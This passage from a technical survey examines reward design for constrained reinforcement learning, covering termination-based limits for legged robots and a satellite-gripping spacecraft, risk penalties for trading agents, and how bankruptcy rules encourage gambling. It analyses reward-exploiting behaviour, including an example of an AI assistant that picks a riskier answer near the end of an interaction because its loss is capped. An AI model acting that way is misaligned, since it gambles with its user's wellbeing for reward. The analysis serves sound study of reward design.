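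Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, the robot applies 4, the scale is 2 and p is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. If the expected reward from this step onwards would otherwise be 100 points, it falls to 87.5. At 3.5 newton metres it would be about 94, so reducing the violation raises the expected reward even before the robot can avoid violating the limit. The losses compound, so after ten steps at 4 newton metres, about 26 per cent of the later reward is left.

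This is still a price, expressed as a share of future reward. Multiplying every task reward by 100 doesn't change the trade-off, which removes one common reason for recalculating a penalty. But the price drops when the agent has little reward left to gain. If the time limit is a real deadline, an agent that violates the limit on the last step loses only a fraction of that step's reward, so it may behave much like the hopping robot that threw itself forward just before time ran out.

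The designer also never states how much violation is acceptable over an episode. The settings pᵢ influence how much violation occurs, but the designer can learn the amount only by training the robot and measuring it.

### Results on a real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces, which makes these hard limits whenever a violation is as large as the worst recent one. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore at first. When every limit had a p of 1 from the start, the robot again learned nothing.

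The CaT researchers compared their method, on flat ground in simulation, with N-P3O, their own version of a method that adds a term to the policy update for constraint violations above the allowed level. Averaged over four training runs, the robot trained with CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 per cent for N-P3O.

They then ran policies trained in simulation on the physical robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The platform was about as high as the robot itself. All three versions in the table use CaT, and the middle columns give the success rates in per cent:

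| Version | Stairs, head-on | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed rewarded | 100 | 42.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 | 0.5% |
| Walking speed set as a limit | 97.5 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 1.7% |
| Rules for a natural gait applied everywhere | 50 | 40 | 30 | 17.5 | 3.7% |

In the second version, straying too far from the commanded speed counted as a violation. This robot climbed the stairs sideways much more often than the one rewarded for its speed, which often didn't attempt the climb. The second version also exceeded the torque limit more than three times as often, which makes sense if the agent has to choose which limit to break.

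The third version applied the gait rules even on rough ground, where the other two versions switched them off. One of these rules was unsuitable there because it kept the body level, and a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting.

This is evidence that limits learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, though the team tested only one robot, relied on an external motion-capture system to measure its surroundings, and ran no competing method on the physical machine. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) later used CaT while training the same type of robot to imitate walking and reaching. They report that limiting the force of its feet on the ground made its movements gentler. The limit still held when a second policy chose which skill to perform.

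### Why the rewards have to be positive

Multiplying future reward by 1 − δ punishes the agent only if that reward is positive. If the agent's expected future reward is −100 points, a violation with a δ of 0.25 raises it to −75, so the agent gains 25 points from the violation. This is the same problem as in the example of the robot and the pit, except that the episode ends partially instead of completely.

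Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) had to redesign a reward for this reason in *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated four-legged robot with an arm was supposed to save power, which designers usually encourage by subtracting points for power use. They instead gave the robot a bonus of e^(−power/μ), where μ is a typical power level. The bonus is close to 1 when the robot uses almost no power and shrinks towards 0 as consumption rises, but never becomes negative.

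In 4,096 test episodes under lunar gravity, the arm's tip ended an average of 4 centimetres from its target. The robot never broke its hard limits on falls, collisions and excessive impacts, and it broke each of its other limits at most 0.08 per cent of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues didn't train a comparison robot without CaT, so these low figures may partly reflect an easy task or generous limits.

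### What problem do these endings solve?

CaT came with a working robot but without a clear account of which constrained problem its optimum solves. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, supply one for a closely related method. At each step, the agent survives with probability

α = e^(−kc)

where c is the total violation at that step and k sets how strict the rule is. The algorithm multiplies the current reward by α and replaces the discount factor γ with γα. With k = 0.2, a violation of 1 leaves 82 per cent of the reward and a violation of 2 leaves 67 per cent.

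Discounting is equivalent to ending the interaction with probability 1 − γ at each step. If the final step is chosen at random in this way, the agent maximises its reward at that step, counted only if it has survived every step so far. The corresponding constraint is that its probability of having survived must be at least some level ρ.

A constant η added to every reward acts as the Lagrangian weight on the survival constraint. The agent collects it only while it survives, so it raises the objective by η times the probability of survival. Adding this bonus is therefore equivalent to penalizing violations of the constraint. If the designer needs a particular ρ, the algorithm can adjust the bonus during training, just as the Lagrangian method adjusts λ. A fixed bonus is often enough, and when the reward has the form 1 − effort, the 1 already serves as that bonus.

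Milosevic and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. Both store the raw violations and recalculate α whenever they reuse old experience, so the stored data stays usable when the strictness changes. AS-SAC extends soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness, and VT-MPO extends MPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. After a simulated death, AS-SAC no longer counts the agent's later choices at all, while VT-MPO gives them no reward but still applies the limit on policy changes to them.

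The main test was walking with simulated human bodies, the most complex of which had 90 muscles. The limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the ground, which was not to exceed 1.3 times body weight. Milosevic and colleagues compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which changes the weight on effort during training. They measured how much of each stride fell within the normal range of human movement, using each method's best point in training. The two methods scored within two percentage points of each other on all three bodies. On the most complex one, VT-MPO reached its best result after 21 million steps and EWA after 90 million. EWA's results also fluctuated more during training, which Milosevic and colleagues attribute to its changing weights. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference in training speed is less certain than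 the similarity in best results.

AS-SAC sometimes did better, matching human movement for nearly 90 per cent of the stride on the simplest body, but its results varied more between runs. All of these experiments were simulated.

### When survival and a budget disagree

A survival constraint isn't equivalent to a cost budget, because policies with the same average violation can have very different chances of survival. With k = 0.2, a policy that always accumulates 10 units of violation before the random final step survives with probability e⁻², or about 14 per cent. A policy that accumulates nothing in 99 per cent of episodes and 1,000 units in the remaining 1 per cent also averages 10 units, but its probability of survival is 99 per cent.

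A budget treats these two policies as equal. The survival constraint strongly favours the second, even if its rare disaster grew to 100,000 units, because an agent can't die more than once. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that the average cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. A survival constraint seems reasonable for a gait that gets worse with every small violation, but it would be a poor choice if the size of the rare disaster mattered most.

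The two agree in the special case where the accumulated violation follows an exponential distribution. An average cost of at most 25 is then equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1 / (1 + 25k), which is one in six for k = 0.2. Milosevic and colleagues checked eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark built around cost budgets, and found that this held best for two running robots.

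Across the benchmark, both new algorithms broke the rules far less than MPO without constraints and still earned competitive rewards. They were also compared with other methods, including CPO and a version of MPO with the improved weight adjustment from control engineering. But in a task where a car has to press buttons, AS-SAC at fixed strictness either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. In another task, neither new algorithm met the limit of 25 after a million steps. After three million, AS-SAC's average cost was 23.3, but the standard deviation was 11.4, so some runs were probably still over the limit.

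### What an average allows

A budget on the average also permits individual disasters. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a spacecraft that grips a dead satellite. It could hit the satellite too hard on first contact and still stay within a budget for average contact force by being gentle afterwards, but that first impact might break the satellite or knock it out of reach.

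One alternative is to apply the budget to each episode separately and show the agent how much is left, as in the version of the car task that tracked the remaining allowance. Good episodes then can't offset a bad one. This doesn't help with the spacecraft, because a single impact could still use up the whole budget.

CaT reduces the reward at the step where the violation occurs, so later good behaviour can't cancel it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set p to 0.9 for the contact-force limit, but the trained policy still exceeded that limit in 0.27 per cent of steps, mostly during the first press against the satellite. Checking every step makes violations rarer and smaller, but not impossible. Milosevic and colleagues state the same limitation for their method and, where certainty matters, recommend combining it with a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

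### When one limit covers several phases

The spacecraft task also revealed a weakness in CaT's automatic scaling. Using a single policy, the spacecraft has to approach a tumbling satellite, press an arm against each of two opposite sides and bring it to rest. It flies at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach, but once it holds the satellite, its body should move at no more than 0.01 metres per second.

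Suppose the designer applies the stricter limit throughout. The approach then exceeds it by 0.09, and since the scale follows the largest violation in each batch, it settles near 0.09. If the spacecraft later drifts at 0.02 metres per second while holding the satellite, the violation is only 0.01. With p = 0.25, the termination probability is

δ = 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.03

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replaced this limit with two. A loose limit of 0.08 applies at all times, and a strict one applies only while an arm touches the satellite. The strict limit has its own scale, based only on violations during contact, so the same drift counts as a large violation. They also raised its p to 0.5. Together these changes raise δ to about 0.5, with roughly a factor of nine coming from the separate scale and a factor of two from the higher p.

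In 1,000 simulated trials, the policy with separate limits stopped the satellite in 99.5 per cent of cases. A comparison policy, trained with a single limit that switched from loose to strict on contact but kept one scale, succeeded in 23.8 per cent. It gripped the satellite every time and lost its grip in only 3.5 per cent of trials, but it couldn't hold still enough afterwards. Switching the limit on contact was therefore not enough without a separate scale.

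Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues explain that the diluted limit exerts almost no pressure. That explanation may be incomplete, because a δ of 0.03 adds up quickly at 50 decisions per second. A spacecraft that drifted like this for one second would keep less than a quarter of its later reward. The maximum in CaT's formula may also matter. While the satellite is spinning too fast, that violation alone can produce a δ of up to 0.25, and the drift then adds nothing to it. Taking the maximum lets a designer add limits without their penalties piling up, but a weak limit can have no effect while a strong one is violated.

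The full design also shifts the reward from approaching to gripping as the spacecraft gets closer, and holds the arms still at a distance. It restricts the arms because the spacecraft weighs 150 kilograms and the satellite as little as 15, so an agent rewarded for closing the gap could reach out and pull the satellite in instead of flying to it. Removing both measures cut the success rate from 99.5 to 54.6 per cent with separate limits but raised it from 23.8 to 36.9 per cent with the single limit, which is harder to explain. The parts of the design evidently interact, so the fall from 99.5 to 23.8 per cent doesn't measure what scaling alone would do in another task.

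The scaling problem follows from the formula, so it could occur in any task whose phases strain the same limit to different degrees. The remedy requires the designer to know when each phase ends. The spacecraft's contact sensor detects this, but many tasks have no such signal.

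## Do risk penalties make trading agents safer?

Designers of trading agents often subtract a risk penalty from the profit, using a weight they fix before training. An agent trained this way may lose less in a crash, but an investor can get the same protection by putting less money into the market. The penalty is only worth having if the agent gives up less profit than that investor would. Few studies make this comparison, and in several of them it isn't clear that the penalty caused the result.

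### Rewards built from profit and volatility

The simplest reward is the change in account value, as in the first section's trading example. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three years of trading competitions with 200 participants. Four of the five tasks used this reward, and only one of those four added a penalty for high risk. A common variant is the log return, log(vₜ₊₁ / vₜ), where v is the account value. It measures gains in proportion to the account, so a 1 per cent gain earns the same reward on a small account as on a large one. Without discounting, both rewards give a steady rise the same total as a volatile one with the same starting and ending values.

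The Sharpe ratio does distinguish them, but it describes a whole period, while a learning algorithm works better with a reward at every step. John Moody and Matthew Saffell dealt with this around 2000. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, credit them with pioneering the direct optimisation of such performance measures. Their differential Sharpe ratio rewards each return according to how much it raises or lowers a running Sharpe ratio. Let A be the running average of past returns and B the running average of their squares. Ignoring the risk-free rate, the running Sharpe ratio is A / √(B − A²), and the reward for a new return R is

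D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Suppose past returns average 0.1 per cent a day with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The reward is then 0.91 for a gain of 1 per cent, 3.75 for a gain of 5 per cent, and −6.35 for a loss of 5 per cent. But the reward for a gain of 20 per cent is only 0.15, because such a large gain increases the measured volatility so much. In this example, the reward starts to fall once the day's gain exceeds about 10 per cent.

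Few investors would object to a gain of 20 per cent, so many designers penalise only losses. The downside deviation does this:

σ_down = √[(1/T) Σ max(0, −Rₜ)²]

Daily returns of 2, −1, 3 and −2 per cent have a downside deviation of 1.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.1 per cent. If the 3 per cent gain were 10 per cent instead, the downside deviation would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise to 4.7 per cent.

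Another common term is a turnover charge, β|wₜ − wₜ₋₁|, where w is the share of the account invested and β is a weight. The account value already reflects the real cost of trading, so the charge penalises each trade a second time. With a real cost of 0.1 per cent and a β of 0.0015, selling everything and buying it back later lowers the reward by about 0.5 per cent of the account, of which only 0.2 per cent is real money. The agent then has no reason to sell ahead of an expected fall of 0.4 per cent, so a turnover charge can work against a penalty for losses.

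### Three ways to charge for a drawdown

A drawdown penalty can apply to the level of the drawdown at every step, to increases in it, or to every change, with a refund when the account recovers. The table gives the total charge for three paths, at 1 point per percentage point and without discounting:

| Path of the account | Level | Increases only | Every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 100 to 90 on day 1 and stays there until day 20 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
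| The same, but recovers to 100 on day 21 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Falls from 100 to 99 and recovers, ten times in 20 days | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The charge on the level depends on how long the drawdown lasts, so a fall that took one day costs 200 points.

A penalty on increases in drawdown is simply a penalty on daily losses, because on a losing day the account's previous peak doesn't change and the drawdown grows by exactly the day's loss as a share of that peak. Ten separate losses of 1 per cent, each recovered before the next, therefore receive the same total penalty as one fall of 10 per cent, although the deepest drawdown is only 1 per cent in the first case. Squaring each increase, as Abbade and Costa's environment does, gives the single fall a penalty of 100 points and the ten small losses a total of 10. However, ten losses of 1 point in a row also total only 10, so a slow slide from 100 to 90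 is still penalised lightly.

Penalising every change in drawdown is potential-based shaping, with minus the drawdown as the potential, so everything between the first and last steps cancels. With no drawdown at the start, only the final drawdown counts. An agent that loses 60 per cent of the account halfway through and recovers it by the end therefore receives no net penalty for the interim risk. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, the penalty for the final drawdown cancels too. If the designer penalises the plain change in drawdown with γ = 0.99, a small penalty for the delay remains, since recovering the 10 points lost on day 1 offsets only 8.2 of them on day 21.

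The charges also have different effects on an agent that has already lost money. Suppose its account is 10 per cent below the peak with 20 days left. Under the charge on the level, moving everything into cash would add 200 penalty points over those days, and recovering one percentage point today would avoid 20 of them. The penalty therefore gives the agent an extra reason to stay invested, which the designer probably did not intend. A bet with equal chances of full recovery and a drawdown of 20 per cent would leave the expected charge unchanged. Squaring the level makes that bet unattractive, because the bet would then raise the expected daily charge from 100 to 200. The charge on increases makes the agent more cautious however far the account has fallen, because it penalises further losses but adds no reward for recoveries beyond the profit.

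### Is the agent safer, or just holding less?

If an investor puts half their money into a fund and keeps the rest in cash that earns no interest, the gains, losses, volatility and maximum drawdown all roughly halve, while the Sharpe ratio hardly changes. A smaller drawdown is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned when to take risks.

Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, report enough figures to make the comparison. PPO-HRAP is their own method. Their agents chose each day how much of an account to invest in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. They trained the agents on data from 2010 to 2017, used 2018 and 2019 to choose settings, and tested on 2020 to 2022, with a trading cost of 0.1 per cent. The table's last column, which is not from their paper, gives the approximate return from buying and holding just enough of the fund to have the same maximum drawdown, with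 the rest in cash.

| Strategy, one training run | Return | Maximum drawdown | Return of fund and cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.6% |
| PPO, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.6% |
| PPO, penalty on variance | 13.6% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| PPO, penalty on drawdown level | 5.9% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.6% | 18.5% | 9.5% |

The agent rewarded only for profit learned to buy the fund and hold it. The two ordinary penalties reduced the drawdown, but an investor could have done nearly as well by holding less of the fund. The Sharpe ratios were nearly the same, at 0.34 for buying and holding, 0.34 for the variance penalty and 0.33 for the drawdown penalty.

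In single runs on two other index funds, the agent with the drawdown penalty bought and held, exactly like the agent without it. The penalty apparently had a large effect on one fund and none on the others. A charge proportional to the amount invested could explain this, because halving the investment would halve both the expected profit and the expected charge. The best choice would then be to invest everything if the expected profit is larger, and nothing if the expected charge is larger. For example, if a fund gains 0.04 per cent a day on average with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, its average daily loss, counting gains as zero, is about 0.38 per cent. With a charge on daily losses, the best choice is full investment if the charge's weight is below about 0.1, and cash if it is above. With a penalty on variance, the best choice can be to invest only part of the money, because variance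 grows with the square of the amount invested.

The baseline results need caution, though, because they don't fit the averages Duong and Huynh give over five training runs, which should include the run in the table. In that run, an agent trained for profit with soft actor-critic (SAC) had a maximum drawdown of 34.1 per cent. Its five-run average is given as 4.7 per cent, but that run alone would bring the average to at least 6.8 per cent. The results for the variance and drawdown penalties don't fit their averages either. The drawdown-penalised agent has an average maximum drawdown of 35.5 per cent, slightly worse than buying and holding. Either the settings changed between the two experiments or one of the tables contains errors. If the averages are right, the agent with the smallest drawdown had no risk penalty.

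### When a trading rule does most of the work

PPO-HRAP easily beat the mixture of fund and cash. Its results were consistent across the five runs, with an average return of 27.3 per cent and an average maximum drawdown of 18.8 per cent. But the method combines the penalty with a fixed trading rule based on recent price trends and the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the US stock market to be. The rule's target is to invest 100 per cent of the account when prices are rising and the market is calm, 50 per cent when prices are rising but the VIX is high, and −80 per cent (a bet that prices will keep falling) when prices are falling and the VIX is very high. The share actually invested is 60 per cent of the rule's target plus 40 per cent of the agent's choice.

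The reward also pushes the agent towards the rule:

r = log return − λ × increase in drawdown − 0.02(w − w*)² − 0.0015 × turnover

Here w is the share invested and w* is the rule's target. The drawdown weight λ is normally 0.05 and rises to as much as 0.125 when the VIX is unusually high. The third term is probably the most important. If the agent expects the fund to gain 0.04 per cent a day, and we ignore the other two penalties, the reward is highest when w is only 0.0004 / (2 × 0.02) = 0.01 above w*, or 1 per cent of the account. The agent would have to expect a gain of 0.4 per cent in one day to deviate by 10 per cent of the account. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore copy the rule almost exactly.

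Duong and Huynh describe the method as a hybrid of rule and learning, but they didn't test the rule alone, the blending without the penalties, or the rule blended with a constant choice of full investment. On the 2018 and 2019 data, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.49 as the rule's share of the decision rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and it was 0.48 at 70 per cent. They rightly chose 60 per cent from these results rather than from the test data, but because the range stopped at 70 per cent, the results don't show whether the learned part was needed.

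The strategy also traded about 51 times the value of the account in three years. With trading costs of 0.1 per cent, this came to roughly 5 per cent of the account, and costs of about 0.3 per cent would have wiped out its lead over buying and holding. Large investors can probably trade such a popular fund for less than 0.1 per cent, so the lead may survive in practice. The study supports the narrower claim that reducing exposure in volatile, falling markets worked well from 2020 to 2022, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to do this from a drawdown penalty.

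### Do the terms have sensible sizes?

A penalty can also have a very different effect from the one its designer intended because the terms of the reward are on different scales. Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained a PPO agent to trade 30 technology-heavy NASDAQ stocks with this reward:

r = 0.0001 × (change in account value / starting value) − 0.1 × drawdown²

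A gain of 1 per cent of the starting value adds 0.000001 points, while one day at a drawdown of 10 per cent subtracts 0.001 points, a thousand times as much. Even a single day at a drawdown of 0.32 per cent cancels a 1 per cent gain. The best policy would therefore be to hold almost no shares, since an account entirely in cash has no drawdown.

In the test period from 2019 to 2023, with a trading cost of 0.1 per cent, the released version of Yerra and Allam's trained agent gained 190 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 42.5 per cent. Holding equal amounts of the same stocks gained 244 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 36.7 per cent. The agent did worst when a drawdown penalty should have helped most. It lost 9.8 per cent in March and April 2020, while the equal holding gained 2.5 per cent, and it lost 39 per cent in 2022, while the equal holding lost 29 per cent. It beat the equal holding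 only in the recovery between those two periods.

One possible explanation is that the program doesn't match the printed formula. If the program multiplied the change in dollars by 0.0001, a 1 per cent gain on a million-dollar account would earn 1 point, while the penalty for a day at a 10 per cent drawdown would still be 0.001. The penalty would then be far too weak to matter, which fits the results better. Another possible explanation is that PPO failed to find the cautious policy.

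The average return over 21 training runs was 195 per cent, so the gap to the equal holding wasn't due to one unlucky run. But Yerra and Allam didn't train an agent without the penalty, so the study can't show whether the penalty helped or hurt. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model's scores for news articles would help, and they present the reinforcement learning part as a diagnostic. The useful lesson for designers of risk penalties is to put a typical gain and a typical drawdown into the formula before training.

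The reward that Srivastava and colleagues propose has a similar problem with units. It adds four terms:

R = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × σ_down + w₃ × (μ − μ_b) / β + w₄ × (annual return − risk-free rate) / β

Here μ and μ_b are the average daily returns of the agent and of a benchmark, such as a share index, and w₁ to w₄ are weights. β is the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and not the turnover weight. The last term is the Treynor ratio, which is like the Sharpe ratio but divides by beta instead of volatility. The return terms are annual, while the downside deviation is daily. Suppose a portfolio has a beta of 1, gains 0.05 per cent a day and has a daily downside deviation of 1 per cent. With equal weights and a risk-free rate of zero, the two annual terms together are about 25 times as large as the risk term. Srivastava and colleagues mention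 that a designer may want to rescale the terms.

Dividing by beta also creates a loophole, because when the benchmark is falling the agent can increase the third term without limit by moving closer to a pure cash holding. Suppose the benchmark falls by 0.05 per cent a day and the agent puts a share β of its account into it and keeps the rest in cash. The third term is then 0.05 × (1 − β) / β per cent, which is 0.45 per cent for a share of 10 per cent and almost 5 per cent for a share of 1 per cent. To argue that the reward is bounded, Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays above a minimum such as 0.3, but their agent may also take neutral positions.

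They tested the reward with PPO on individual stocks, at a trading cost of 0.1 per cent. On the chip maker NVIDIA, the agent's profit peaked at 42 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 8 per cent, while competing strategies from a commercial platform reached 38 per cent with drawdowns of up to 15 per cent. On the retailer Costco, the agent's profit peaked at 22 per cent and the competing strategies' at 20 per cent. For another chip maker, Broadcom, they report an annual return of 36.4 per cent and compare it with the long-run average of the S&P 500. That comparison doesn't show whether the agent did better than someone who held Broadcom shares.

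Srivastava and colleagues don't give the number of training runs or clear training and test dates, and they have no agent trained on profit alone. They chose the weights by comparing agents on historical data and don't mention keeping separate data for the final test. If they tested on the same data, the results are too optimistic. The results illustrate what the reward can produce, but they can't show that the risk terms reduced losses.

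### What happens when a designer adds or removes penalties?

The direct way to find out whether a penalty helps is to train the same agent with and without it. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, did this with an agent that traded euros against dollars every hour. The reward could have up to 11 terms. Profit had a weight of 1, and most of the others were much smaller, such as 0.05 for drawdown, 0.10 for trading costs and 0.12 for adding to a losing position. Forced closure of the account had a weight of 2. Saidd fixed the weights before the main experiments and switched on more terms from one version to the next:

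| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 0.41 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 0.64 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 43.2% | 0.69 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 0.59 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 24.6% | 0.41 | 7.7% |
| 7 (all terms) | 57.1% | 0.77 | 2.3% |

Adding more penalties didn't consistently improve the results. Version 6 had more penalties than version 3 but earned less and had a deeper drawdown. Every other version had a smaller drawdown than the one trained for profit alone, and the version trained with the full reward did best on all three measures.

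These figures all come from the agent's training data, which runs from 2022 to 2024. Saidd deliberately left the available 2025 data unused and makes no claim about performance on new data. A flexible neural network can learn the peculiarities of three years of prices, including when to avoid losses it has already seen. A maximum drawdown of 2.3 per cent on those prices is therefore no evidence that the agent would be safe in 2025.

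Each version also had only one training run. The full-reward agent used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Switching to the older DQN reduced the return from 57 to 25 per cent, a bigger difference than between the full reward and profit alone. Another experiment, whose settings appear to match those of version 7, returned only 13 per cent. The Sharpe ratios are also puzzling. For the simple comparison strategies, such as buying and holding, they equal the annual return divided by the annual volatility, but the same calculation for the full-reward agent gives 3.6, not the reported 0.77.

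The simulator is more realistic than many, with bid-ask spreads, commissions, financing costs and forced closure when losses are too large. So the experiment is a useful warning that one penalty can change the effect of another, but it can't show which penalties a designer should use.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*GIFT*, 2026) made a similar comparison on data outside the training period. A language model writes extra inputs and reward terms for a PPO agent before the test begins, and is not used after that. The reward is the portfolio's return after costs, minus a penalty on the squared level of the drawdown, plus terms for goals such as low turnover and diversification. They tested the method on portfolios of five large US stocks and cash in six successive windows from late 2020 to the end of 2023, with a trading cost of 0.1 per cent.

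In the technology portfolio, removing the risk-based reward terms raised the maximum drawdown by 3.05 percentage points on average and lowered the return by 0.57 points and the Sharpe ratio by 0.13. An agent that only held more stock would have a deeper drawdown but about the same Sharpe ratio, so holding less stock probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of these terms. This is better evidence for risk penalties than the studies above provide, but the terms were removed together, so the contribution of the drawdown penalty is unknown.

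The average Sharpe ratio is also hard to interpret, because the technology portfolio lost money in two of the six windows. When returns are negative, higher volatility moves the ratio closer to zero, which looks like an improvement. The Calmar ratio, the annual return divided by the maximum drawdown, has the same problem. An annual loss of 20 per cent gives a ratio of −0.8 if the maximum drawdown is 25 per cent, but −0.67 if it is 30 per cent. This may be why the average Calmar ratio rose slightly when Wu and colleagues removed the risk terms, even though return and drawdown both got worse.

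They also tried a fixed risk reward without the language model, and compared it with plain PPO using the same inputs. The fixed reward did better on all five performance measures in three windows, on two or three measures in two others, and on none in the first half of 2023, when the market was rising. This pattern would be expected if a risk penalty works like insurance, which costs money when nothing goes wrong. But four of the five measures depend on the return, so doing better on all five is much weaker evidence than doing better on five independent measures.

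### More training runs don't add market history

Wang and colleagues warn that trading policies are sensitive to random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's initial settings and its random choices in training. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how large this effect is. But every run is tested on the same prices, so the results don't show how the agents would have done in a different market.

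PPO-HRAP's Sharpe ratio was 0.3 higher than that of buying and holding over a three-year test. For daily returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.6 for this test. Comparing two strategies on the same days removes some of the uncertainty, but probably not enough to rule out luck. The standard deviation between PPO-HRAP's five runs was only 0.06, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

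The stock studies with clear dates also have overlapping test periods. Duong and Huynh, Yerra and Allam, and Wu and colleagues all tested their agents on the recovery after the pandemic crash and on the falling market of 2022. If a penalty or trading rule happened to suit those years, it would look good in all three. Reducing the standard error of a Sharpe ratio to 0.2 would take about 25 years of test data, and markets may change too much in that time for the oldest data to be relevant.

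## What do loss limits and position limits teach a trading agent?

An agent trained with a risk penalty can still take any position whose expected profit outweighs the penalty. Trading environments usually have stricter rules as well. The episode may end when the account is empty, the simulator may reject orders above a certain size, or a safety rule may sell everything in a crisis. These rules also change what the agent can gain or lose, so they affect the strategy it learns, sometimes in the opposite way from what the designer intended.

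### Bankruptcy encourages both caution and gambling

An agent that expects future profits has a reason to be careful, because it earns nothing after going bankrupt. But if it can't lose more than its remaining cash, someone else covers any further losses, which makes large bets attractive. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) separate these two effects mathematically. They call the incentive to gamble limited liability, after the rule that shareholders don't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts.

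Suppose an agent has 10 dollars left. It can take a certain gain of 1 dollar, or an even bet on winning or losing 30 dollars in which it can lose only its 10. Let V be the value of being able to continue trading, assumed for simplicity to be the same after either gain. The two actions are then worth:

- sure gain: 1 + V
- bet: ½(30 + V) + ½(−10) = 10 + ½V

The agent gambles if V is below 18. If the full loss of 30 counted, the bet would be worth only ½V, so the agent would never choose it while V was positive.

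V usually falls as the end of the episode approaches, because less time remains to earn anything. An agent that is short of cash may therefore trade carefully for most of the episode and gamble near the end. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this pattern. Under certain conditions, an agent with little cash chooses the action most likely to keep it solvent when plenty of time remains, but ignores how severe bad outcomes could be when little time remains. With enough cash, it picks the action with the highest average reward.

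They also give an example outside finance, in which an AI assistant loses its user if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer raises satisfaction by 7 points on average. A very detailed one raises it by 4.5, because it has a 5 per cent chance of lowering satisfaction by 100. But if the assistant has only one answer left to give and satisfaction stands at 10, neither answer can lower it by more than 10. The average gain is then 8 points for the moderately detailed answer and 9 for the very detailed one, so the assistant gives the very detailed answer.

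The agent can also become too cautious. If V is 200, the agent in the betting example will risk its last 10 dollars on an even bet only if the prize is above 212 dollars. A firm that could top up the account after a loss would prefer the bet to the sure gain for any prize above 12 dollars.

### Making the agent pay for the whole loss

A terminal penalty D for going bankrupt lowers the value of the bet by ½D, so the agent gambles only if V is below 18 − D. With a penalty of 8 the threshold falls to 10, and with a penalty of 18 the agent never gambles while V is positive.

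The program has to subtract this penalty after it limits the loss to the agent's cash. If it adds the penalty to the loss of 30 and then applies the limit, the agent still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse this case and conclude that the designer has to reward an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome, because penalising the outcome doesn't work. In the betting example, a bonus of more than 9 − ½V for taking the sure gain would be enough. Most designers of trading simulators can avoid the problem, though, because they decide where in the program the penalty goes.

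A fixed penalty may also be too small if the agent can increase its bets. For an even bet of L dollars, where L is at least 10, the agent gambles if V is below L − 12 − D. With bets of 300 dollars and a penalty of 18, it gambles whenever V is below 270. Charging the agent for the shortfall, the L − 10 dollars that somebody else has to pay, works for bets of any size because the agent's reward then includes the full loss.

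A position limit can remove the incentive without a penalty. If the agent can't bet more than 12 dollars, the sure gain is better whenever V is positive. With b dollars left, the largest safe limit is b + 2, so the limit has to shrink with the account, which a limit set as a fixed number of shares doesn't do.

*An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) limits the agent's position to one it always has enough cash to close after the largest price move the designer considers possible, including trading costs. This matters most for short selling, where a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Suppose an agent has 10,000 dollars, the share price is 100 dollars, the fee is 0.1 per cent and the designer assumes the price can't rise by more than 10 per cent in one step. The agent could then sell about 979 borrowed shares. If the price jumped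 by 20 per cent, it would owe about 9,800 dollars more than it had, so the rule protects against bankruptcy only if price moves stay within the assumed maximum.

The stock-trading agent from the first section can't gamble with other people's money in this way, because it buys shares only with its own cash. If its account falls from 8,100 to 7,600 dollars and the episode ends, its reward includes the whole 500-dollar loss. When the agent expects to earn a profit in the remaining days, the loss limit's only effect is to make it more careful. But if it expects to lose money, it gains from ending the episode early, like the robot that walked into the pit.

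### A market maker that stopped trading

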